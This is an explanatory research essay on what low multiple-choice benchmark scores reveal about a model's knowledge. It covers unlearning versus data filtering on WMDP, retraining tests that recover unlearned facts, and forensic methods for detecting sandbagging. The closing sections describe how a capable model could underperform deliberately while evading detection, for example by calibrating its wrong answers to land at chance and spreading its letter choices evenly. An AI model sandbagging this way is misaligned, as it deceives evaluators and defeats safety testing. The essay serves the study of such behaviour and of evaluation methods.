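Retraining a model is most informative when researchers know how the model came to lack the facts. They can arrange this through unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, or through pretraining data filtering, which removes the documents on a subject before training starts. Either method can leave a model with a score near chance, so researchers can test whether a model with such a score still has the knowledge.

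Much of this research uses WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe it as a set of four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security that cost over $200,000 to write. The questions test knowledge close to dangerous information, on the assumption that a model without this knowledge probably lacks the dangerous information too. The benchmark had 4,157 questions in the original paper, but the current version has 3,668. *ICCU* (2026) breaks these down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

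Li and colleagues state that models with low scores "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". They interpret high scores more cautiously, because a model may know the facts without being able to combine them, but low scores call for the same caution.

### Unlearned models that score near 25%

The WMDP paper also introduced an unlearning method called CUT, which later work calls RMU, as *Exploration Hacking* (2026) notes. RMU changes a model's internal activity when it reads text on the unwanted subject and tries to leave it alone on other text. The method lowered WMDP scores a great deal and general knowledge, measured by MMLU, only a little:

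| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after RMU | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

A model might store knowledge that doesn't show up in its answers, so Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right answer from the unlearned models' internal states. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for prompts that would extract an answer also failed, although the researchers tried it on only one question from each of the two subjects. They concluded that RMU does more than hide the information superficially.

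That conclusion didn't hold up when Deeb and Roger (2024) tested the unlearned Zephyr model that the WMDP team had released. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, they briefly retrained the model, and it regained most of its lost accuracy. A classifier can use only the activity that a model produces for a given prompt. RMU scrambles that activity, so the classifier finds little even if the weights that used to produce the right activity are mostly intact.

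### Retraining on some facts and testing others

If researchers retrain a model on the facts they then test, a better score proves nothing, because the model may simply have learned them again. Deeb and Roger avoided this by retraining on one set of facts and testing on another:

1. Collect facts that are no help in guessing one another. For example, learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't tell a model that Pac-Man came out in 1980.
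2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts, which here means 628 questions.
4. Test it on the remaining 157.

Retraining on the Spanish king couldn't bring back the Pac-Man date if unlearning had removed it. It could if unlearning had instead taught the model a general habit of not producing such facts, because retraining could undo that habit for all of them at once.

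This fits their definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the weights of the trained model, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the answer had been 1949 and the training text had said so, the weights after unlearning would be no different in any predictable way. Nobody can calculate this for a real language model. High accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining does show that the quantity isn't zero, provided that the model can't guess those facts from the others.

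Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One was RMU, one made the target text less probable, and one trained the model on wrong answers. The facts came from dates of twentieth-century events, from MMLU, and from a version of WMDP with 785 questions, which they had thinned out to remove overlaps. They measured success as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

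The original model is retrained too, so any benefit from practising the format appears in both scores. For facts that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method, as long as it had done little harm to other knowledge. Even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 25%, retraining still restored much of the accuracy on dates, so the model still had the dates despite its low scores.

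Two further experiments show how far to trust the test. Deeb and Roger first taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the birthdays must still have been in the model. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. They also retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best score on the held-out ones was 31.2%. That is slightly above chance, but it was the best result from six learning rates, with six passes through the data at each rate. Random guessing with that many independent tries on 157 questions would also be expected to reach a best score of about 31%.

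The date questions are better evidence than the WMDP questions because their options are four years, and length gives no clue to which is right. On WMDP, retraining could teach a model that the longest option is often right, which would raise its score on the held-out questions without restoring any facts.

### What a recovery rate of 88% means

The recovery rate uses raw accuracy, so it is well above zero even if no knowledge returns. Suppose the original model scores 60% on four-option questions. An unlearned model that still guesses after retraining scores 25%, and its recovery rate is 25/60, or 42%. A recovery rate of 88% corresponds to an accuracy of 52.8%. Corrected for chance, the recovery is

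$$\frac{0.528 - 0.25}{0.60 - 0.25} \approx 79\%.$$

The size of the correction depends on how well the original model did:

| Original model's accuracy | Recovery rate if it only guesses | An 88% rate, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 63% | 68% |
| 60% | 42% | 79% |
| 80% | 31% | 83% |

If the baseline is the 31.2% scored by the model with no knowledge, rather than 25%, the figure in the middle row falls to 75%. Deeb and Roger also put the sampling error of each accuracy at up to 5.5 points, which in the 60% example gives the recovery rate a margin of about 12 points either way. None of this changes their main finding that most of the knowledge was still in the model after unlearning, and that the low score was poor evidence of its removal.

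A low recovery rate is harder to interpret. When the researchers taught a model the invented birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned them, two of the three methods gave recovery rates under 35%. If the original model scored about 98%, guessing alone would give 26%, so little of the knowledge came back. The researchers suspect that facts added late in training are easier to erase, but they also note that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. The test can therefore detect remaining knowledge but can't prove that none remains.

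Later studies have mostly found the same weakness in newer methods. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) recovered unlearned facts without supplying any new information. For five methods, it generally recovered more with questions requiring several reasoning steps than with direct ones. It concludes that low accuracy on direct questions "does not necessarily imply successful unlearning". *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied networks that had learned logical clauses and found that an erased clause could return after training on unrelated ones. One explanation it offers is that erasure often changes the weights only slightly, so almost any further change may undo it. Another is that related clauses share internal features, so training on one can rebuild what another needs.

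### Keeping the subject out of training

Filtering should give a clearer case of missing knowledge, since a model can't store what it was never trained on. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the available text and some after removing documents related to biological threats. Their strong and weak filters both removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage, but the weak filter let more through in a shorter final stage.

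O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, which has 1,273 questions. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on it. To build a more robust set, the researchers showed three larger models only the answer options, and these models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. The researchers then removed the 405 questions that all three models got right, which they call "shortcut" questions, leaving 868.

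| Training data | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

(The strong filter's last two scores actually combine to 39.3%, so one figure in that row must be slightly off.)

On the full set, the strongly filtered model's 39.9% looks like a fair amount of knowledge. Yet it is lower than the score for choosing the longest option. On the robust questions, 34.7% is still significantly above 25%, but 25% may be the wrong baseline there too. The paper's figures are enough to work out how the three larger models did on these questions without reading them. The first got 54.67% of 1,273 right, or 696 questions. Subtracting the 405 shortcut questions leaves

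$$\frac{696 - 405}{868} \approx 33.5\%.$$

The same calculation gives 28.7% and 26.8% for the other two. So a model that sees only the options can score between 27% and 34% on the robust set, and the filtered models' scores of 33.9% and 34.7% may reflect very little knowledge.

Strong filtering cut the part of the score above a 25% baseline by 47%, compared with the 33% cut that Anthropic reported for its own filter. With a baseline of 33.5%, strong filtering's cut is 88%.

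However, the larger models' scores may be too high a baseline for a filtered model. Filtering lowered accuracy on the shortcut questions from 73.3% to 49.1%, so the filtered model is probably worse than the larger models at guessing from the options, and some of its 34.7% score could reflect real knowledge. Testing the filtered model on the robust questions with only the choices shown would help determine how much.

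### Controls for other explanations

O'Brien and colleagues also ran several checks on whether missing facts caused the filtered models' low scores. The table lists what each check found and the explanation it counts against.

| Check | Result for filtered models | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze format, 1,076 questions | At chance | Facts that the lettered format hid |
| Practice on about 99,000 multiple-choice items from other subjects | Rose from 33.9% to 35.8% | Too little experience of the format |
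| Retraining on Wikipedia articles | No change | Facts behind a fragile block |
| Retraining on about 300 million tokens of related biology | Slower recovery than unlearned models | Facts stored and easy to restore |
| A passage containing the answer | Good scores | Inability to read the questions or use letters |

The cloze result helps explain the 34.7% score, because the model's advantage over chance disappeared once it could no longer compare the options. If a model's true accuracy were 25%, its results on 1,076 questions would typically be enough to show that it was within about 4 points of chance, so a little knowledge could still go unnoticed.

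The researchers ran the practice check on the weakly filtered model, after removing any items that might teach the missing biology. Practice raised this model's score by 2.0 points and the unfiltered model's by 2.1, so the gap between them barely changed. Unfamiliarity with multiple choice therefore can't explain the gap.

The retraining check with Wikipedia articles is the easier of the two to interpret. A model learns little or nothing about specialist virology from general articles, so any rise in its score would have to come from knowledge it already had. O'Brien and colleagues ran the same check on models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, disrupts internal activity on the unwanted subject. Those models quickly regained their lost accuracy, while the filtered models didn't.

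Retraining on related biology is a more ambiguous test, because it can teach a model the facts as well as uncover ones it already had. The filtered models did learn, but they took longer than the unlearned ones in nearly every comparison, over 10,000 training steps. In earlier work, retraining had usually reversed unlearning within several hundred steps.

The open-book check used a separate set of 1,000 questions, each with the summary of a biology paper that contained the answer. Filtered models did well with the summary, so they could follow the questions and pick the right letter but lacked the information. (This also limits filtering as a safeguard, because a model that can search the web may find what its training left out.) Models treated with circuit breaking did badly even with the summary, so missing facts can't be the only reason for their low scores.

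WMDP scores can also rise without any gain in knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers to make them false, then trained filtered models on the rewritten papers. They expected scores to fall, but scores often rose, even though false papers shouldn't teach true facts. The researchers suspect that the papers' vocabulary helped the models exploit cues in the questions, although some true statements may also have survived the rewriting.

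These findings come from fairly small models that O'Brien and colleagues trained only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the biology questions. A stronger model might work out more of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

### Comparing filtering and unlearning on the same models

Researchers can compare filtering and unlearning most clearly when they apply both to the same kind of model. Rathi and Radford (2026) did this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and filtered out individual tokens as well as whole documents, because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from short phrases scattered through English pages, which a filter that removed only French documents would have missed.

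The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Cloze scoring showed a similar pattern. When the models had to write their own answers to common health questions, another language model judged the answers from those filtered by token about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One filtered model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. A model that had the facts but struggled to choose answer letters should have done better on these written answers.

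Rathi and Radford also measured how well each model predicted medical text, a test that uses no questions or answer options. After the strictest token filtering, the largest model predicted this text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

They then retrained the models on medical text until each predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. The model treated with RMU needed only a 13th as much text as the model with the strictest token filtering, and two-thirds as much as the model with document filtering. Yet when retraining began, the RMU model had been substantially worse than the others at predicting medical text. Its performance at that point would have suggested that it had the least medical knowledge, although it had kept more than the others.

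Slow relearning doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, though. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) rescaled the internal numbers of a filtered and an unfiltered model in a way that left every answer unchanged. Before rescaling, the unfiltered model took 125 training updates to reach 60% accuracy on the biology questions used for retraining, and the filtered one took 150. After rescaling, the unfiltered model took 225, although it had lost no knowledge. Rescaling the filtered model in the opposite direction made it learn about as well as the unfiltered one.

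This matters most if a developer might have made a model hard to retrain, on purpose or by accident. It matters less in experiments like O'Brien's, where the models have the same design and training and differ mainly in their data. Deeb and Roger raised a related problem in 2024, that nobody knows how many updates should count as fast unless they can compare with a model that truly lacks the knowledge.

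Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, had such a model. They used facts about fictional authors, so they could train a second model that had never seen the facts to be unlearned. They then retrained each model on 40 of the 400 questions and measured how much the average probability of the right answers rose:

| Model | Rise in probability of the right answers |
|---|---|
| Never saw the facts | 0.05 |
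| SHRED, their own unlearning method | 0.15 |
| NPO, an earlier unlearning method | 0.47 |
| RMU | 0.67 |

The first row shows how much a model learns from the 40 questions alone. Anything beyond that probably comes from knowledge that survived unlearning. By this measure, SHRED removed much more knowledge than RMU did, but not all of it. Because the facts were invented and added late in training, they may also have been easier to remove than real ones, as the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's study were.

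### How low an unlearned model should score

It is tempting to treat 25% as the score of a perfectly unlearned model on WMDP. But some of the questions test harmless knowledge, which the model should keep. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) checked 128 of the cybersecurity questions by hand and judged that 20 weren't dangerous. The model it studied, Gemma 2 9B, scored 58% before unlearning. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed on the others, it would score

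$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 30\%.$$

The same calculation gives about 28% for Zephyr-7B, which started at 42.9%. RMU lowered its score to 24.9%, so the model may have lost some harmless knowledge too.

The texts that researchers use for unlearning also match the questions poorly. WMDP comes with biology and cybersecurity documents that many methods make a model forget. Hu and colleagues searched these documents for keywords from the right answers. They found at least one keyword for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of those matches were accidental. For example, "address" referred to a location in a computer's memory in one answer but to a network device in the document.

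They examined five of the cybersecurity matches and found that only one document taught something relevant to its question. From this they estimate that the documents cover 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. Five matches are far too few for such a precise estimate, and the 95% interval for all the questions runs from about 2% to 29%. The keyword search will also have missed answers made up of short words. Still, even if the documents covered 29% of the questions, most of the test would be uncovered.

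If the documents teach so few of the answers, forgetting them should lower the cybersecurity score only slightly. SHRED lowered it by 3 to 5 points. RMU lowered Zephyr's score by 18 points, almost to chance, which suggests that RMU interfered with the whole subject instead of removing particular facts.

The biology scores suggest the same. O'Brien's strongly filtered model was trained on almost no text about the subject and still scored 39.9%, because the options contain so many cues to the answers. Zephyr scored 29.3% after RMU, although it had once contained much more knowledge of the subject. The two models differ in other ways, but a model that had lost only the dangerous facts should still be able to use the cues. RMU seems to have removed that ability as well. Zephyr's score is therefore weaker evidence of missing knowledge than the filtered model's, even though it is closer to chance.

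In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed how easily this interference spreads to other subjects. They replaced one wrong option in each of a set of harmless MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the unlearning documents. The original Zephyr model generally did better on the altered questions, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. The RMU version lost nearly 30 points on college biology and 28 points across all subjects, which brought it close to chance. It still knew those subjects, since it could answer the same questions without the added term.

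An evaluator can use the same method on any model that is supposed to have unlearned a subject. A near-chance score on that subject is not good evidence that the facts are gone if the model's score on unrelated questions drops sharply when a word from the subject appears among the wrong options, or if the model can't pick out an answer it has just read in a passage.

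## What a score below the chance rate shows

On 200 four-option questions, a guesser gets 39 or fewer right only about 4% of the time, and 35 or fewer about 1% of the time. A model that scores 35 is therefore probably not just unlucky. Its accuracy is 17.5%, or −10% after correcting for chance, and a negative score can't measure how much the model knows. Ignorance alone would leave the model at the chance rate, so something else must be making it choose the keyed answers less often.

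### Five causes and how to tell them apart

The table lists the usual causes, with a check for each.

| Cause | Check | What happens if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A misconception or a tempting distractor | Ask for free answers, and replace the favoured distractor | The model writes the same wrong answer, or its score rises without that distractor |
| A reversed or disputed key | Have specialists answer without seeing the key | The specialists agree with the model |
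| Questions kept because models failed them | Test the model on fresh, unscreened questions | The score rises |
| A position preference that misses the key | Rotate the options through every position | The average returns to the chance rate or above |
| Deliberate avoidance | Retrain briefly on correct answers to other questions | The score rises on questions outside the retraining set |

An evaluator can usually separate two of these causes by running the check for either one. Rotating the answer options separates a position preference from all the other causes, because it puts the correct answer in each position equally often.

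A misconception and a wrong answer key are harder to tell apart, because in both cases the model picks the same option whatever the order and argues for it when asked an open-ended question. Only evidence from outside the model can show whether the model or the key is right. Misconceptions also overlap with selected failures, and testing the model on fresh questions shows how common its misconceptions are across the subject.

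Deliberate avoidance of right answers can look like a misconception if the model keeps choosing the same plausible wrong answer. Retraining on other questions can help tell the two apart, because it can undo a general habit of avoiding right answers but not a specific false belief. This test isn't conclusive, though, since a model might keep avoiding right answers after a little retraining.

### Low scores that nobody intended

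The best-known historical case is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. Its 817 questions cover subjects that many people are wrong about, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and the popular answers appear many times in the human writing that models are trained on. On the multiple-choice version, none of the models tested clearly beat random guessing, and larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with similar wording, which suggests that they had learned popular falsehoods along with everything else. Selection also lowered the scores, because Lin and colleagues dropped draft questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. Strong models no longer score this low, and they can pick most of the correct answers from the options alone.

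Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, replaced the right answer to each question with "None of the other answers", which became the correct choice. In the question about the Boardwalk club, for example, "Oasis" would be replaced and the model would have to reject the three other bands. Accuracy fell by between 10% and 93% across 16 models, and several large models dropped below chance. Models trained to reason lost much less accuracy, and size was a poor predictor of how much a model lost.

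Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the drop as a weakness in reasoning by elimination. Memorisation may also contribute, since scores fell further on public questions from MMLU than on a private set. But the right answer is now always "None of the other answers", so a model that tends to avoid "none" options would score close to zero whatever it knew. It would help to add control questions that keep their real answer and include this phrase as a distractor. Suppose a model picks the phrase 12% of the time when the phrase is right. If it also picks the phrase 12% of the time when the phrase is wrong, its choice doesn't depend on the question. If it picks the phrase only 1% of the time when the phrase is wrong, the model is using some knowledge, even though 12% is less than half the 25% chance rate on a four-option test.

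### When the key is expert opinion

The causes are harder to separate if the answer key records a preference instead of a fact. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer, so guessing gives 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart.

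The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the key 60% of the time, and the lowest agreed about 41% of the time. Researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the researcher who set the key agreed with it an estimated 77% of the time. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reported a rerun with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two models scored near chance and one scored below it.

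For one pass over 92 pairs, the standard error of a score at chance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 5.2 \text{ points}.$$

A model scores significantly below chance on a one-sided test only if it gets 37 or fewer answers right, or about 40%. A score under 50% but above that threshold means very little, because if three models answered by flipping coins, at least one would score under 50% about 84% of the time.

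Even a standard error of 5.2 points is probably too small, because the 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals and some proposals appear in ten pairs. If the pairs were as informative as 50 independent pairs, the standard error would be 7.1 points.

The range of scores doesn't look unusual either. If 19 independent guessers each judged 92 separate pairs once, the best would score about 60% on average and the worst about 40%. Baig and colleagues averaged each model's results over two prompts and both orders of the proposals, which would bring scores closer to 50% if the models guessed anew each time. The spread therefore fits models with steady preferences unrelated to the experts' better than it fits models that guess at random each time.

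Fable 5 seems to have picked up some of what the researchers valued. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, more than three standard errors above chance. Its score also rose from 48% to 60% when it used more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score each proposal separately.

### Noise, missing judgement or different judgement

Research taste is subjective, so the labels may be unreliable, but random label errors can only pull a good score down towards 50%, not below it. They also don't explain why most models did so much worse than the researchers. Suppose there is a consensus view of each pair and every researcher matches it independently with probability a. Two researchers then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Setting this to 77% gives a ≈ 87%, so a model that always matched the consensus would score about 87%.

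Noise in the models' choices explains part of the low scores. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, and the models whose probabilities changed most tended to score lowest.

The models also seem to have judged the proposals differently from the researchers. The researchers were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt. The models saw the same instructions, but their explanations suggested that they relied on the prompt 42% of the time when two proposals answered the same prompt, and 5% of the time when the prompts differed. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt from the 18 same-prompt pairs, models improved by 17 points.

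Fable 5 scored 60% on all 92 pairs, or about 55 right, and 69% on the 74 pairs left after removing the same-prompt ones, or about 51 right. If both figures describe the same runs, it got only about four of the 18 same-prompt pairs right, or 23%. Guessing would do that badly about 1.5% of the time. The sample is tiny and the figures are rounded, but this looks like a below-chance score with a known cause, since the model was judging by something the researchers had set aside.

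The researchers often disagreed with one another too. Before discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time across all confidence levels, which is close to chance. Few people would conclude that they had no research judgement. Baig and colleagues traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21% to differences in how heavily the researchers weighted importance, tractability and novelty. Another 17% arose because one researcher had misread the proposal.

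Time may also have been a problem. A commenter on the forum LessWrong worked out that the researchers in *TASTE* had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and argued that neither they nor the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion. The models couldn't search the web or discuss their choices with anyone.

Scoring research by its results avoids relying on disputed preferences. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had them design experiments for a separate coding agent to run. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much experimental computing as the best human attempt to reach the same score (a ratio of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). So at least one model can judge experiments well when the results can show whether it was right. But Sherburn chose the problems, and much of the difficulty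 in judging a proposal is deciding whether its problem is worth solving. *TasteVal* weakens the inference from low agreement to poor research judgement in general, but a model could do well on it and still be poor at choosing which safety project to fund.

Repeating each pair several times in both orders would show whether a model that scores 50% is guessing or consistently applying a criterion of its own. If it is applying one, experts could read the reasons it gives and judge whether they are sound.

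### The forensic test for feigned memory loss

Clinical psychologists have long used low scores to catch people who pretend to have lost their memory. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) describes the logic of these symptom validity tests. Suppose a claimant says an injury has destroyed their memory. A psychologist shows them 50 pictures, then shows each one beside a new picture and asks which they have seen before. Someone with no memory of the pictures should get about 25 right. They would get fewer than 16 right in only about one test in 300, so a claimant who scores 15 has probably recognised many of the pictures and deliberately chosen the new ones instead.

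The test rarely produces false alarms, but it misses many people who are pretending, because a person who wants to look forgetful can answer at random or get a few extra questions wrong. Cacioli notes that scores below chance are rare even among people who fake their symptoms, which is why clinicians combine several tests.

Adding options makes deliberate avoidance harder to detect. Suppose a test-taker knows a share k of the answers, avoids the right option on all of those and guesses on the rest. The expected accuracy is (1 − k)/c. On n questions, this falls below the chance rate by

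$$k\sqrt{\frac{n}{c-1}} \text{ standard errors}.$$

A ten-option test needs nine times as many questions as a two-option test to detect equally well that a test-taker is avoiding answers they know to be correct. If they know 20% of the answers and avoid them, the test needs roughly 155 questions with two options, 460 with four and 1,400 with ten to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level.

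### Telling small models to underperform

Cacioli tried the forensic approach on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question under four kinds of instruction, for a total of 24,000 trials. One instruction told the model to underperform deliberately and answer like a much weaker model. Cacioli decided in advance that the approach would look promising if at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below 10%.

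None did; the lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama in law. Qwen and Phi mostly did not follow the instruction and gave the same answer as before on 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama followed it, and its accuracy in economics dropped from 49.2% to 30.0%, but it did so by moving its answers towards the middle of the list, choosing E 32% of the time and F 26% of the time. On physics questions whose right answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 points, although it was supposed to fail.

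The test could have detected complete avoidance in six of the 12 combinations, but probably not in the six that covered physics and law. After the correction for multiple tests, a score had to be about 6% or lower to count as below chance. The models normally scored between 26% and 34% in physics and law. If they either knew an answer or guessed, avoiding every answer they knew would have lowered those scores only to between 7% and 8%. More questions wouldn't have changed the result, though, because all 12 scores were well above 10%.

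Another instruction told the models to pick the option they thought least likely to be correct:

| Subject | Qwen, normal | Qwen, least likely | Phi, normal | Phi, least likely | Llama, normal | Llama, least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 33.8% | 3.0% | 25.7% | 5.4% | 27.4% | 10.8% |
| Law | 30.0% | 12.0% | 27.4% | 8.4% | 26.4% | 15.1% |
| Psychology | 63.2% | 5.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | 57.6% | 34.3% |
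| Economics | 54.6% | 2.4% | 52.2% | 3.0% | 49.2% | 24.7% |

Cacioli writes that the low scores for Qwen and Phi would still be significantly below chance after a correction for multiple tests, but this is true only of the four between 2.4% and 3.0%. Each figure in the "least likely" columns comes from only about 167 questions, so the two scores of 5.4% are significant at the ordinary 5% level but not after the correction, and neither law score is significant even without it.

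Still, Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers when the instruction told them how, but telling them to underperform didn't have that effect. Llama did respond to the instruction to underperform, but its accuracy stayed above 10% in every subject, even when it was asked for the least likely option.

Asking for the least likely option could also help test an honest model with a near-chance score. Qwen's 2.4% in economics means that, after correcting for guessing, it avoided the right answer on about 76% of questions (1 − 10 × 0.024), though the 95% interval is wide, from about 40% to 91%. Its normal score of 54.6% corresponds to knowing about 50%. A model may recognize that an answer is plausible without being able to choose it over nine others. But it could also pick whichever option looks silliest, so the evaluator should also ask for the least likely option without showing the question.

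### Rotating the options

Llama might have preferred E and F because of what the options there said. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, tested this by moving every option between one and nine places along the list, using the same models and 2,000 questions. Only Llama changed its behaviour enough to be informative. Its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7% when the instruction was to underperform, and rotation hardly affected its choice of letters:

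| Llama, told to underperform | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 51.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Rotated order | 49.9% | 17.5% | 12.8% |

The planned test of individual questions was less clear. Llama gave the same letter before and after rotation on 37.3% of questions, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set for following position. It followed the content on 19.7%. Two independent sets of answers with these letter preferences would match about 31% of the time, so the 37.3% is less impressive than a comparison with the 10% chance rate suggests. The experiment shows that Llama strongly prefers the middle of the list overall, but not that it chooses a fixed letter for each question.

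Llama's knowledge still affected its answers despite its position preference. With the options rotated, it chose E 72.1% of the time when E was correct, compared with 49.9% of the time overall. If it had been avoiding right answers, it would have chosen E less often than usual when E was correct. When the answer was at A, its accuracy was 4.3%. A test with most of its answers at A would therefore have given a score well below chance, and an evaluator who relied on the forensic logic would have wrongly concluded that Llama was avoiding right answers.

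Cacioli suggests checking for sandbagging by looking at how evenly a model spreads its answers across the letters, because Llama's answers are spread much less evenly when it underperforms. This check needs only the model's answers, but models that aren't sandbagging can also favour a letter, and nobody has yet measured how often other stressful or unusual prompts would cause the same shift. The effect also varied between experiments. Llama chose E on 32% of questions in the original and 51% in the follow-up, where Phi's earlier preference for J didn't return.

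A capable model could sandbag without leaving either signal. If it knows 80% of the answers on a four-option test, it can answer a quarter of those correctly, miss the rest on purpose and guess on the remaining 20% of questions. Its expected score is 20% + 5% = 25%, and it can spread its answers evenly across the option letters. According to Cacioli, Taylor and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to sandbag could imitate weaker models well enough to defeat accuracy-based detection methods. A score at the chance rate is therefore no evidence that a model is trying.

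Cacioli's experiments can't show how common such behaviour is. Cacioli tested three models with at most eight billion parameters and explicitly asked them to do badly, and only one complied. A larger model with an incentive to fail, rather than an instruction, might avoid right answers based on their content. That could push its score below chance, which didn't happen with any of these three models when they were told to underperform. A larger model might instead keep its score at 25% to avoid detection, because evaluators look for below-chance scores.
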